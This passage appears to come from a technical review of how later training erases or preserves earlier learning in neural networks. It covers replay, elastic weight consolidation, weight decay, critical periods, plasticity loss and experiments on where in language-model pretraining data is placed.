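Training on new data lowers the old loss when the gradients of the old and new losses point in similar directions, and raises it when they point in opposite directions. Later training can therefore improve an old behavior, damage it or leave it unchanged, depending on the data.

A network with only two weights can show the damage. Its loss is ½(w₁ − 1)² on task A and ½(w₁ + w₂ − 3)² on task B. Training on A from zero gives w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. Training on B then raises both weights equally, because they have the same gradient, and stops at w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1. The loss on B is now zero, but the loss on A has risen from 0 to 0.5. Setting w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2 would have solved both tasks, but gradient descent went to the nearest solution for B, and the loss on B is zero at both solutions.

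Replay puts the missing term back into the loss. If a fraction p of the data comes from task A, the loss becomes p × L_A + (1 − p) × L_B. For any p above zero, this is zero only at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, although a small p makes learning slower. This may be why 1 percent replay prevented so much forgetting in the experiments by Bethune and colleagues. When one set of weights works for both tasks, the old data do not have to outweigh the new. The proportions matter if the tasks conflict, for example if the same prompt needs two different answers.

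Replay requires keeping the old data, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues considered that impractical for a long series of tasks. Their alternative, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty for moving weights that were important to the old task:

L = L_B + Σ (λ/2) × Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

Here θ*ᵢ is the value of weight i after task A, Fᵢ estimates how sharply the loss on A curves as that weight changes, and λ sets how much the old task counts. In the example, F is 1 for w₁ and 0 for w₂, so the penalty holds w₁ at 1 and training on B moves only w₂. An equal penalty on both weights, with λ = 2, would end at w₁ = 1.5 and w₂ = 0.5, which solves neither task. (These artificial springs have nothing to do with the elasticity that Ji and colleagues report.)

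Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same pattern in real networks. They trained a network to recognize handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels in a different fixed way for each task. With plain gradient descent, the network lost the earlier tasks. An equal penalty left too little freedom to learn the new ones, while the weighted penalty let the network learn them and keep the old ones. On sets of ten Atari games with a maximum total score of 10, plain training stayed below 1 because the program never learned to play more than one game at a time. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) confirmed the digit results in a replication with the same title, and found that the weighted penalty made learning new tasks slightly harder.

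### How much of an early update survives?

Weight decay is another way for later training to wear away earlier training. AdamW, the usual version of Adam for language models, multiplies every weight by (1 − learning rate × weight decay) at each step before adding the new update. An update made at step t therefore shrinks at every later step. With d for the weight decay and T for the last step, the fraction that remains at the end is

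(1 − η₍t+1₎ × d) × (1 − η₍t+2₎ × d) × … × (1 − η₍T₎ × d)

At a constant learning rate this is very close to e raised to the power −(η × d × remaining steps).

| Later training | Steps | Learning rate | Weight decay | η × d × steps | Earlier update remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long pretraining run | 100,000 | 0.0003 | 0.1 | 3 | about 5% |
| Fine-tuning | 3,000 | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 0.003 | 99.7% |

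Weight decay strongly favors recent updates within a long pretraining run. But it has almost no effect during fine-tuning, and developers sometimes set it to zero, as they did for SFT and DPO in the OLMo 2 study. So it can't be the reason a short fine-tuning phase changes a model's behavior.

The calculation tracks weights, but a behavior can disappear while the updates that produced it remain. Kalajdzievski's model lost half of its refusals even though LoRA left its original weights unchanged. Behavior depends on the sum of the updates, so a small update can cancel the effect of a much larger one on a particular kind of prompt.

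When weight decay has left only 5 percent of a model's first update, the model may still retain more than 5 percent of what it learned first. A model learns common words and basic grammar early, and nearly every later batch reinforces them. Early updates also determine where later ones start, so they can have lasting effects even after most of their own contribution has decayed.

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, measured how far the weight calculation goes. They took finished models of 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters and computed the loss again on every training batch, in the original order. A dip in this curve marks data that the final model predicts unusually well. If only the surviving size of an update mattered, the dips would follow that size. In a run whose learning rate rose and fell in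 cycles, they did so late in training, but early updates with a substantial surviving size had left little trace in the loss. The researchers therefore added a second factor:

depth of dip ≈ √c × fᵐ

Here c is the surviving size of the update, f is the fraction of training completed when the batch arrived, and m is a fitted exponent. If m = 3, the second factor is 1/8 for a batch seen halfway through. The formula predicted the shape of the curves with a correlation of about 0.98. Bergsma and colleagues attribute the second factor to drift, meaning that as all the other weights change, an old update stops being useful for its own batch even if it is still there.

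### Single facts fade unless training repeats them

Forgetting also happens within pretraining, where neither the objective nor the kind of data changes. In an early demonstration, *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) inserted sequences of random tokens, with 1 to 100 copies of each, at one point in the training of a 110-million-parameter language model. They then tested whether the model's loss could distinguish these sequences from similar ones it had not been trained on. Sequences with more copies took longer to forget, but within 10,000 steps the test did no better than random guessing on any of them.

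Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, followed the process step by step. They resumed the pretraining of OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and inserted invented passages, such as an account of a government of Mars. Some passages appeared once, some ten times in the same words, and some in ten different paraphrases, 100 steps apart. Each exposure made the correct completion more probable, and the gain then shrank until the next exposure. After the last one, the fraction R of the gain that remained fell as

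R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a × log(t₂ / t₁)

so a model lost as much between steps 100 and 200 as between steps 1,000 and 2,000.

For exact recall of repeated passages, the constant a was 0.26 in a checkpoint that had trained on 170 billion tokens, 0.25 at 500 billion and 0.20 at 1.5 trillion. A lower a means that new facts last longer, but the difference disappeared when the researchers trained all three checkpoints at the same constant learning rate. It was therefore probably due to the latest checkpoint's lower learning rate rather than its longer pretraining.

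Chang and colleagues compared ten identical copies with ten paraphrases. The copies gave a larger gain, but it faded faster, and after 2,000 steps the two were about level. This doesn't contradict Jagielski and colleagues, who compared many copies with few.

They infer that a model learns a fact only if the fact reappears before the gain from its last appearance is gone. The gains then accumulate until the model can state the fact. If the interval between appearances is too long, the model never learns the fact, however long it trains. Cutting the batch size from 2,048 sequences to 128 made the longest interval that still allowed learning dozens of times shorter in tokens.

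This suggests a different reading of the data-volume account. A common fact may last through pretraining because the corpus keeps repeating it, which is a form of unplanned replay. Post-training continues this repetition for some behaviors and stops it for others. Training on English chemistry text, for example, still gives the model practice with grammar, as almost any English dataset would, but no practice with refusals.

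### Does the order of the data affect memorization?

*Pythia* (2023), the report on a family of open models with a public training order, found that the text its 12-billion-parameter model had memorized was spread evenly across training. The researchers gave the model the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and checked whether it reproduced the next 32 exactly. If later training wore away earlier facts, the model should have remembered text from the end of pretraining best.

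Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, studied the same model family with a finer measure. They recorded how much better a model predicted a group of sequences after training on it, and subtracted the change over the same period on text outside the training data. The last groups were memorized best, and many earlier groups showed no statistically detectable effect by the end of the first pass through the data. Lesci and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those based on exact reproduction because the measures and statistics differ. This is plausible, because exact reproduction is all or nothing and misses most changes in probability.

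In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and inserted the same book passages, biographies and test questions into a different quarter of each run. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter, the final model had not memorized them. When they appeared only in the last quarter, it memorized more than a model that had seen them throughout training. The texts and the number of copies were the same, so the difference comes from when the model saw them, which also determined the learning rate at that point and how much training followed.

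*Pythia* also tested whether changing the data late in training changes a behavior. The researchers resumed training from checkpoints and repeated the last 7 percent, 21 billion tokens, with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. On sentences that link pronouns to occupations, models of all four sizes became less stereotyped. The largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, went from favoring the stereotyped pronoun to favoring the other one. The first 93 percent of training had taught the original association, so the data-volume and primacy accounts both predict that it would survive. Part of the change may be a general preference for feminine pronouns, but the change is still large for such a short period of training.

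### Is the end the best place for good data?

Developers act on something like the recency account when they save their best data for midtraining. This is a form of curriculum learning, which goes back to a 2009 paper by Bengio and colleagues and classically orders examples from easy to hard. Curriculum learning has often given disappointing results. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur tested many orderings on image classification in 2021 and found that random order usually did about as well, except when training time was short or the labels were noisy.

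In language models, learning rate decay can reduce the advantage of coming last in training. Little later training can overwrite what the model learns from the final data, but its updates are also smallest then. In *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on data sorted from lowest to highest quality. This order clearly beat random order at a constant learning rate, but much of the advantage disappeared under the usual decay. When they used a milder decay and averaged the last few checkpoints, the sorted data improved the average benchmark score by 1.64 percent over random order.

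In an extreme case, Meta's developers tried finishing Llama 3 models on the training problems of two mathematics benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter model improved a great deal, but the 405-billion-parameter model did not. Bergsma and colleagues point out that the larger model's final phase had 40 million tokens in batches of 16 million, or about three updates, while the learning rate fell from 0.0000008 to zero. By the rough bound from the first section, each weight could move by only about one millionth.

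Bergsma and colleagues also tested placement directly by training ten models of 610 million parameters on 50 billion tokens each, with a block of 5 billion code-heavy tokens in a different tenth of each run. When the learning rate dropped to 1 percent of its peak after 70 percent of training, the best place for the code was before the drop. *Straight to Zero* (2025) reports that models whose learning rate stayed constant or fell only tenfold strongly overfitted to the end of their training data, while models whose rate fell to zero did best on batches from slightly before the end.

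The learning rate schedule can even reverse the effect of late data. In the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), raising the share of curated data in the last 10 percent of training gave the best score when the learning rate had stayed high until then, but slightly lowered the score when the rate declined gradually throughout training.

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) is the most systematic of these studies, with more than 250 runs. In its main experiments, a 630-million-parameter model that had already trained on 200 billion tokens of web text trained on another 21 billion tokens, which included a fixed amount of mathematics. The model learned mathematics better from earlier exposure, mixed with web text, if the learning rate fell throughout this period, but pure mathematics at the very end worked best if the rate was constant. The best results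 came from introducing the mathematics while the learning rate was high and lowering the rate only near the end. In all 19 sweeps, the best decay covered the last 10 to 40 percent of the period that contained mathematics.

The latest training therefore has the advantage only if the learning rate is high enough for it to change the model. These experiments measure what a model has learned by the end of a phase, which may differ from what remains after the next phase. The same caveat applies to inserting documents about AI behavior late in training, which is discussed in a later section.

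### Continued pretraining

Continued pretraining resumes next-token prediction on new data after a base model is finished. It is a useful test of recency because the objective stays the same. Ibrahim and colleagues showed in 2024 that raising the learning rate again, lowering it again and replaying some of the old data can produce a model about as good as one retrained from scratch on the old and new data combined.

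Bergsma and colleagues continued training a 3.9-billion-parameter model, already trained on 900 billion tokens, for another 18 billion. The new data included a block of 1.3 billion tokens rich in mathematics. The block helped more when placed in the middle of this phase than at the end, at all three learning rates they tried. At the highest rate, though, the model finished the phase worse at predicting mathematical text than it started, even with the block in the middle.

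Replay reliably preserves performance on the old data, but its effect on the new data varies. In *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together*, mixing in web text kept the loss on web text lower under both the constant and the falling learning rate, but it improved mathematics only when the rate was falling from the start. With a fixed amount of mathematics, adding replay spreads the mathematics over more steps and starts it earlier, when a falling learning rate is still higher. The gain probably came more from that higher rate than from the web text itself.

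### How much do ordinary models forget?

Given these mechanisms, each phase of post-training might largely wipe out the one before. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, tested this on nearly 30 pairs of models, each pair taken from before and after a training stage. They used 12 benchmarks with close to 100 subdivisions, and counted the questions that a model answered correctly before the stage and incorrectly after it. An average score can hide such losses, because a model that forgets the name of one president and learns another's gets the same score.

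On multiple-choice questions, some of these losses are lucky guesses that later went wrong. For questions with k options, the researchers estimate the share as

(1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

and subtract it. If accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80 to 70 percent, the correction is 0.2 / 3 × 0.3, or 2 percentage points. (The paper's own worked example subtracts about 4 points, which does not match its formula.) They call forgetting low if it affects less than 10 percent of questions, moderate from 10 to 20 percent, and high above that.

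| Stage | Forgetting | Newly correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on code or mathematics | Low to moderate | Few |
| Instruction tuning | Low to moderate, with peaks in culture and general knowledge | Moderate, especially in mathematics |
| Reasoning training of a base model | Mostly low, but moderate for knowledge and high for culture | Many in mathematics and logic |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | Low | Few, except in mathematics |
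| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, much data | Mixed | Mixed |

Larger models generally forgot less. The researchers group the SFT and RL reasoning stages together because they saw similar patterns in both. In controlled comparisons, however, RL often causes less forgetting than SFT, as a later section explains.

This is much less forgetting than the continual-learning literature suggests. Harmon and colleagues list ten earlier papers on language models and classify the forgetting in seven of them as high. Some of the loss in their own measurements came from models failing to follow the expected format. A coding model asked about a president might give the name and then continue with code, which made the answer hard to extract. In such cases the model may still have the knowledge.

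Even so, "moderate" forgetting is not trivial. A model that truly knew the answers to 75 percent of the questions and lost 15 percentage points has lost a fifth of its knowledge, as measured by the test. The sample also consists of released models, whose developers chose the data and settings carefully and would probably have discarded a run that badly damaged the model. The results therefore describe careful training, and don't show that gradient descent protects old knowledge without such care.

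The mapping gives only limited support to the idea that a phase's size determines how much it erases. Small reasoning datasets caused little forgetting, as expected. No single factor explained the differences among models trained on large datasets, though broader data seemed to reduce forgetting. The OpenThinker models, trained on a mix of domains, mostly showed low to moderate forgetting, while the OpenCodeReasoner models, trained on code, forgot a great deal. The benchmarks all test knowledge and reasoning, so they do not measure how well refusals last.

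## Does what a network learns first leave a lasting mark?

According to the primacy account, behaviors learned earlier last longer. Much of the research usually cited for it measures how early training affects what a network can learn afterward. A network can completely forget its first task and still be better or worse at the second because of it, so only the survival of an early behavior directly supports the primacy account.

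### Early blur and permanent damage

In biology, a critical period is a stretch of early life in which poor sensory input causes permanent damage. Kittens with one eye covered in their first weeks may never see normally with it. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for the same effect in a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. At the start of training, they blurred every image by shrinking it from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging it back. Then they trained the network on sharp images for 160 epochs (passes through the data), the same number as a control network. When the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final network made up to three times as many errors as the control.

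They also moved a 40-epoch window of blur to different points in training. The blur did the most harm at around epoch 30, when the network was improving fastest, and little or none later. The amount of blur was the same each time, so the difference in harm came from the timing.

The damage also depended on the kind of disturbance. Turning the images upside down or shuffling the labels left no lasting effect. Replacing the images with pure noise did less harm than blurring them, probably because the network learns nothing from noise but learns from blurred images that there is no fine detail to find.

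To explain the timing, Achille and colleagues measured Fisher information, which elastic weight consolidation uses to decide which weights to protect. If a weight shifts by a small amount δ, the KL divergence between the old and new outputs is proportional to F × δ², where F is that weight's Fisher information. Total Fisher information across the weights rose steeply early in training, then fell while accuracy kept improving slowly. Sensitivity to blur followed almost the same curve. After a long period of blur, the network relied on its upper layers, and its middle layers stayed underdeveloped even after the images became sharp. The similarity between the two curves is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that the rise in Fisher information causes the critical period.

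The lasting effect in these experiments is a deficit. Achille and colleagues did not test whether the network kept any skill with blurred images, so the result shows that early training can impair later learning but not that early behavior persists.

### Warm starts and resets

A warm start means beginning a new round of training from the weights of the last one, as every phase after pretraining does. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained one image classifier on half of a dataset and then on all of it, and another on the full dataset from random weights. Both fitted the training images perfectly, but the warm-started network was less accurate on new images. With plain gradient descent, it scored 51.7 percent and the fresh network 56.2 percent. With Adam, the scores were 74.4 and 78.0 percent. Even a few epochs on the first half were enough to reduce accuracy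 on new images.

Ash and Adams then tried many combinations of learning rate and batch size. Some warm-started networks matched the fresh ones, but they took about as long to train, and their final weights had little correlation with their starting weights, which suggests that training had largely erased the first round. A better remedy was to shrink the old weights toward zero and add a little noise before continuing. The second round still included the first half of the data, so this study can't show what a network retains after it stops training on earlier data.

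*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) reports more severe damage in RL. The programs in the study store past experience in a buffer and train on it repeatedly. One program, which controlled a simulated four-legged robot, collected 100 data points and made 100,000 updates on them before normal training resumed. It still had not recovered after almost a million more steps.

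A network that behaves badly early in training also collects bad data, which could explain its later failure. To test this, researchers gave a new network the stored experience of a program that had failed because it made too many updates per step. The new network learned quickly, so the data were good enough and the problem was in the old network's weights. Periodically resetting the last layer of an Atari-playing network, while keeping its stored experience, raised its typical score across 26 games from 0.380 to 0.478.

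This primacy bias is partly an effect of the amount of training rather than its order. The oldest experiences stay in the buffer longest, so the network trains on them most often. The result is a poor guide to RL on language models, which usually discards each answer after one or a few updates.

### Losing the ability to learn

Loss of plasticity means a network gets worse at learning new things the longer it trains. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long series of equally difficult tasks, each requiring the network to tell two kinds of image apart. An earlier version, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, 2023), reports that accuracy fell from 89 percent on an early task to 77 percent on the 2,000th, about the level of a network with no hidden layers.

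In a second experiment, Dohare and colleagues added image classes five at a time and kept training on the old ones. At first the network did better than one retrained from scratch on the same classes. By the time it was training on all 100 classes, its accuracy was 5 percent lower. Many of its units had become dormant (almost never active), and the rest had become more alike. The decline stopped when the researchers continually reset a small fraction of the least-used units to random values.

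Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the effect in language models of 5 to 314 million parameters, not counting embeddings. They trained the models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and then repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After every cycle, they trained a copy on Vietnamese to see how quickly it learned. The two smallest models began to get worse right after the first cycle. The 83-million-parameter model improved until the seventh, by which time it had seen about 3,400 tokens per parameter, or 20 times the figure for Olmo 3 Think. The decline started later in larger models, but the delay grew more slowly than model size. Current large models are probably far from this point.

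Loss of plasticity depends on how much training a network has had, and its first task plays no special role. A network that learns poorly can still forget what it already knows. Springer and colleagues found that small models pretrained for a very long time lost more of their old abilities in fine-tuning than models pretrained for less time. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues regard this as a form of plasticity loss.

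### Two languages in sequence

People who move to a new country as adults rarely forget their first language, but those who move as young children may lose it. In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models also come to retain their first language without any special mechanism. They trained GPT-2 and RoBERTa models, with 125 to 137 million parameters, on 600 million tokens of one language for six epochs, then on the same amount of a second language. They paired English with German and English with Finnish.

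The models learned the second language at least as well as models trained on a mix of both languages from the start, but they forgot almost everything about the first. Extending each phase from 6 epochs to 48 did not entrench the first language. The results were human-like only when the researchers added elastic weight consolidation after the first language. The models then kept much of the first language and learned the second one worse.

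This is close to the equal-phases design in the first section, and the later phase clearly had more influence. The two languages do not strictly conflict, because a model can learn both, and models trained on mixed data did.

A forgotten language can still leave traces. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) used speech recognition networks with 109 million parameters to model children adopted abroad. One network trained on German for 8,400 updates and then on French. Within 4,000 updates of the switch, its accuracy on German had fallen to 25.9 percent, nearly the same as the 25.4 percent it scored on scrambled audio, so it was effectively making no use of the sound. It ended up as good at French as a network trained only on French.

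When they trained it on German again, it reached 70 percent accuracy in 14.3 percent fewer steps than the French-only network and 12.8 percent fewer than a network that had started with English. The second comparison rules out a general benefit from learning another language first. The traces were mostly in the lowest four of the encoder's 12 layers, which process sound before it is sorted into speech sounds. Swapping these layers with those of the French-only network reduced the advantage more than swapping any others.

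More training on the first language did not always leave a stronger trace. In three of the four language switches, the trace roughly doubled between 3,400 and 5,000 updates, then leveled off, and had begun to shrink by 8,400. If the trace depended simply on the amount of data, it would have grown steadily.

### Early data in larger language models

*Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (Harwani and Zheng, 2026) is the largest direct test of early data in language models. It used models of 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. Some spent the first half of training on English, and others spent it on code, mathematics, German or Finnish. All of them spent the second half on a mixture of three parts English to one part of the other data. At all three sizes, the models that did not start with English finished with a higher loss on English, which Harwani and Zheng attribute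 to early data using up capacity.

A simpler explanation is that the models that started with English trained on 2.3 times as much of it in total. Harwani and Zheng respond that each half was long enough for the loss to mostly stop falling. This seems doubtful for the largest model, which trained on only about 530 million bytes of English in the second half, or half a byte per parameter.

Their experiments with small image networks are more convincing, because the second phase was four times as long as the first. Networks that began by memorizing random labels later lost most of that memory, yet the narrow ones still ended up worse at the real task. The gap almost disappeared in wide networks. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) provides similar evidence for text. Pythia models went through the same sequence of learning phases under four different data orders, and the differences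 in training stability narrowed as the models got larger.

Early training can also help. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) first trained small language models on artificial sequences that add and remove items from a stack, with the task of listing what remains. This stage used about 1 percent of the pretraining tokens. They then trained the models on ordinary web text and fine-tuned them on questions that require several linked steps. The early training raised a 135-million-parameter model's score on one benchmark of such questions by 3.9 points, although it did not make the model better at predicting web text. The advantage was present at every checkpoint they tested, through 2.7 billion tokens of text.

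They then inserted the same stack training after 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the web text. The gains were smaller when it came partway through, and there were none on average when it came at the end. The result at the end is hard to interpret, because stack training just before fine-tuning may have damaged the model's language abilities. That objection is weaker for the model that got stack training after 25 percent, because it still had three quarters of its web text to train on.

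This is the best evidence here that being first matters in itself, because the stack phase had its own learning rate schedule regardless of when it came. But the lasting effect was a better starting point for learning multi-step questions. Shinnick and colleagues did not report whether the models could still do the stack task.

### When do examples have the most influence?

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, asked how the final model would change if a single example were missing from one step of training. Retraining for every example would cost far too much, so they approximate. If the example is at step s, and we follow only one direction in weight space, its effect on the final weights is roughly

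η₍s₎ × g × (1 − η₍s+1₎ × h₍s+1₎) × … × (1 − η₍T₎ × h₍T₎)

where g is the example's gradient in that direction, η is the learning rate, and h is the curvature of the loss on each later batch. This has the same form as the earlier formula for weight decay, with curvature in place of the decay setting. If η × h is 0.001, about 37 percent of the effect remains after 1,000 steps and less than 1 percent after 5,000. If h is zero, all of it remains.

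In the two-weight network from the previous section, task B depends only on the sum w₁ + w₂. Its loss therefore has zero curvature along the difference between the weights, and training on B never changes that difference. A network trained on task A and then B ends at w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1, while one trained only on B ends at 1.5 and 1.5. The difference of 1 in the first network is a permanent trace of task A. But that network does worse on A, with a loss of 0.5 compared with 0.125 for the network trained only on B.

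Wang and colleagues applied the full method to a 410-million-parameter Pythia model trained on 1 percent of its usual data. Influence was very high briefly at the start, stayed low for a long stretch, and then rose gradually until the end. They attribute the early peak to large gradients that shrink quickly, so that later batches do less to cancel the first ones. They also divided each score by the learning rate. That rate usually climbs from near zero at the start of training, so the first batches probably had less actual effect than their scores indicate.

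A practical test supports the early peak. Choosing training batches carefully only at the start, for less than 4 percent of training, gave about half the improvement of doing so throughout. The improvement was in the model's general ability to predict text, which a good start could help even if the model forgot everything specific to those batches.

Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, reached a different answer with a different measure. They calculated how far each update moved the weights toward their final values:

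contribution = (distance before the update)² − (distance after it)²

In a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, the average contribution was small at first, peaked around step 40,000 of 143,000, and then declined. The two results are compatible because early updates can determine where training goes without moving the weights far in the final direction. "Influence," like "size," therefore needs a definition, and neither measure tracks whether a specific behavior survives.

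The order in which a network learns things can leave a trace in its internal activity. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on six sets of facts in turn, all about famous people under made-up names. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the network's internal activity as input. The probe distinguished names in the first set from names in the last with about 90 percent accuracy, even for names it had not been trained on. After 30 more epochs of training the model on all six sets mixed together, the probe's accuracy was still about 63 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

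When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model on an old set again, the set's position moved to the "most recent" end, so the signal mostly reflects how recently the model trained on a set, not when it first did. They suggest the signal persists because nothing in the training objective pushes the model to remove it, which fits the zero-curvature case.

### Why might early training leave a mark?

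Early updates may leave a lasting mark by moving the network into a region of weight space that later updates can't move it out of. Achille and colleagues picture the network crossing a narrow pass into a wide valley. Ash and Adams found supporting evidence in logistic regression, whose loss surface has only one valley and where warm starts did almost no harm. But the damage from blurred images grew gradually with the time spent training on them, and Achille and colleagues point out that it should jump more sharply if the network either fell into a bad valley or escaped it.

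A second possibility is that a network builds some features first and reuses them. Higher layers depend on lower ones, so changing a low-level feature disrupts everything above it, and the new task may keep the feature in use. This would explain why the traces of German were in the lowest layers, and why upside-down images did no lasting harm, since edges and textures are useful either way up. If so, general features should last longer than the specific behaviors built on them.

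The third is a reduced capacity to change. Dormant units receive little or no gradient, so training can hardly reuse them. This could make old behavior harder to replace, but language models forgot their first language even after training on it for 48 epochs.

### Is it the order or the learning rate?

Since pretraining usually has the highest learning rate, an early behavior might outlast a later one just because larger updates produced it.

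Several of these experiments rule out a decaying learning rate as the explanation for their effects. Achille and colleagues still found a critical period at a constant learning rate, though it lasted longer. Plantinga and colleagues removed the usual decay to avoid this problem, and their networks switched languages while the rate was still warming up, so the first language did not benefit from a higher rate. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) also used a constant rate when varying the start of the second language, and found that this made a negligible difference to English grammar scores.

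The controlled experiment from the first section, which moves the same documents from late to early in training, would need two pairs of runs to separate the effects of position and learning rate on durability. One pair would use the same learning rate for both positions, and the other would use a low rate for the early documents and a high rate for the late ones. Every model would then get the same further training before the final measurement. Position matters if the early documents last longer in both pairs, but not if the advantage moves with the higher rate.

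Chang and colleagues taught invented facts to OLMo checkpoints, a setup close to the first pair. When the learning rate was the same, facts learned earlier were no more durable than facts learned later.

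## If the amount of data is fixed, does moving it earlier make it last?

Chang and colleagues inserted their invented facts over short stretches of training, and early facts lasted no longer than late ones. Feng and colleagues instead mixed the data for a new skill thinly throughout pretraining. The skill then survived later fine-tuning better, even when the total amount of data for it stayed the same. Their experiment is the most direct test so far of the effect of timing as opposed to the amount of data.

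### Three stages, four pipelines

As in the first section, the models are pretrained on web text, post-trained on a target, and then fine-tuned on something else. Feng and colleagues used four combinations.

| Pretraining | Post-training (the target) | Later fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | Music | Chemistry |
| Web text | Music | Instructions |
| Web text | Instructions | Chemistry |
| Web text | Instructions | Music |

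They varied λ, the fraction of the target dataset that the model also sees during pretraining. At λ = 0 pretraining contains only web text, and at λ = 1 it includes one full pass over the target data. Even at λ = 1, the largest target dataset, with 300 million tokens, makes up only about 3 percent of pretraining for the main 135-million-parameter model and 1.5 percent for a larger one-billion-parameter model.

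The researchers again measure loss on the target right after post-training (immediate loss) and after the third stage (retained loss). To compare how well methods balance the old skill against the new one, they plot each checkpoint's loss on the new task against its retained loss. A method's frontier consists of the checkpoints that no other checkpoint from that method beats on both losses. For example, a checkpoint with losses of 2.8 and 1.9 is excluded if another has 2.7 and 1.6. One method is better than another if its frontier reaches lower losses on both axes.

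### When post-training runs to convergence

In the first experiment, the target was music and the later training was chemistry. Post-training repeated the music data until the loss stopped improving. At that point, the music loss was nearly the same at every λ, but after the chemistry stage it was lower in models that had seen more of the music data early. Feng and colleagues call this benefit latent because no test of musical skill before the chemistry stage would have revealed it.

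They saw the same pattern across many pairs of models that differed only in early exposure, when the later training used instruction data. Most pairs had almost equal losses after post-training but clearly different losses after the third stage.

The early-exposure models had also trained on up to one extra pass over the music data. That may be small compared with the many passes in post-training, but it means this experiment can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of data volume.

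### When the total is fixed

In the second experiment, every model trained on the music data exactly once, with the data split between the two stages. With 300 million tokens and λ = 0.25, for instance, 75 million went into pretraining and 225 million into post-training. The researchers also ran it with totals of 30 and 150 million tokens.

At all three sizes, moving music earlier raised the immediate loss and lowered the retained loss. The data-volume account predicts no difference, since the totals are equal. The recency account correctly predicts the higher immediate loss but not the lower retained loss. The retained loss was lower even though much more training followed the early music. Music spread evenly through 10 billion tokens of pretraining has, on average, about 5 billion tokens after it, or 25 times the length of the chemistry stage.

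The paper is inconsistent about the best split. It reports that retained loss falls steadily as λ rises, which would make λ = 1, with no separate post-training, the best choice. But it also concludes that the optimum lies between the two extremes because the best λ is above zero, which does not rule out 1. Both the paper and *Learning to Remember* (Feng, 2026), a thesis on the same experiments, give a graph but no table of values. The safe conclusion is that some early exposure beats none. An intermediate split makes sense for a developer who also cares about performance at release, which is worst at λ = 1.

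This experiment also used only one learning rate for the chemistry stage, 0.00005, and its reported results include only the losses on music, so they don't show how much chemistry each model learned. If the early-exposure models learned less chemistry, they would also have forgotten less music. The frontiers deal with this problem, but the models on them did not all train on the same amount of target data. So no single experiment holds constant both the amount of target data and success on the new task.

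### Does it hold in larger models?

At 135 million parameters, early exposure improved the frontier in all four pipelines. It also helped the models keep their ability to predict web text. In a billion-parameter pipeline, the ranking of the methods was already visible after 6 percent of the later fine-tuning and stayed the same to the end.

The billion-parameter results are less uniform. Early exposure improved retention when the target was music. Results were mixed for instruction following, the kind of target closest to ordinary post-training. Early exposure helped with Tulu 3, a newer instruction mixture that includes chat, mathematics and safety data. With FLAN, an older instruction collection, it made no noticeable difference to the tradeoff between retaining the instructions and learning the new task. *Mix Early, Forget Less*, a conference abstract, reports the same pattern of benefits,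 but its design and wording are so similar that it adds little independent support.

Early exposure might help only because pretraining has a higher learning rate. The billion-parameter sweep doesn't rule this out, since its post-training rates were all below the pretraining peak of 0.0005. This explanation is less likely for the smaller model, whose post-training rates went up to 0.005.

Feng and colleagues also looked for the effect in OLMo 2 7B, a finished public model. They could not change its pretraining, so they used the base model's loss on each SFT example to estimate how familiar the example was before SFT. Then they trained the SFT model on 52 million tokens of chemistry. Among SFT examples that the model had predicted equally well before the chemistry training, it forgot the familiar ones about a quarter as much as the unfamiliar ones.

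This agrees with the main result, but it is a correlation. Text that a base model finds easy often consists of common words and phrases, and training on the chemistry data would have continued to reinforce those. Familiar examples might last for that reason, whether or not the model saw anything like them early.

### A theory of protected features

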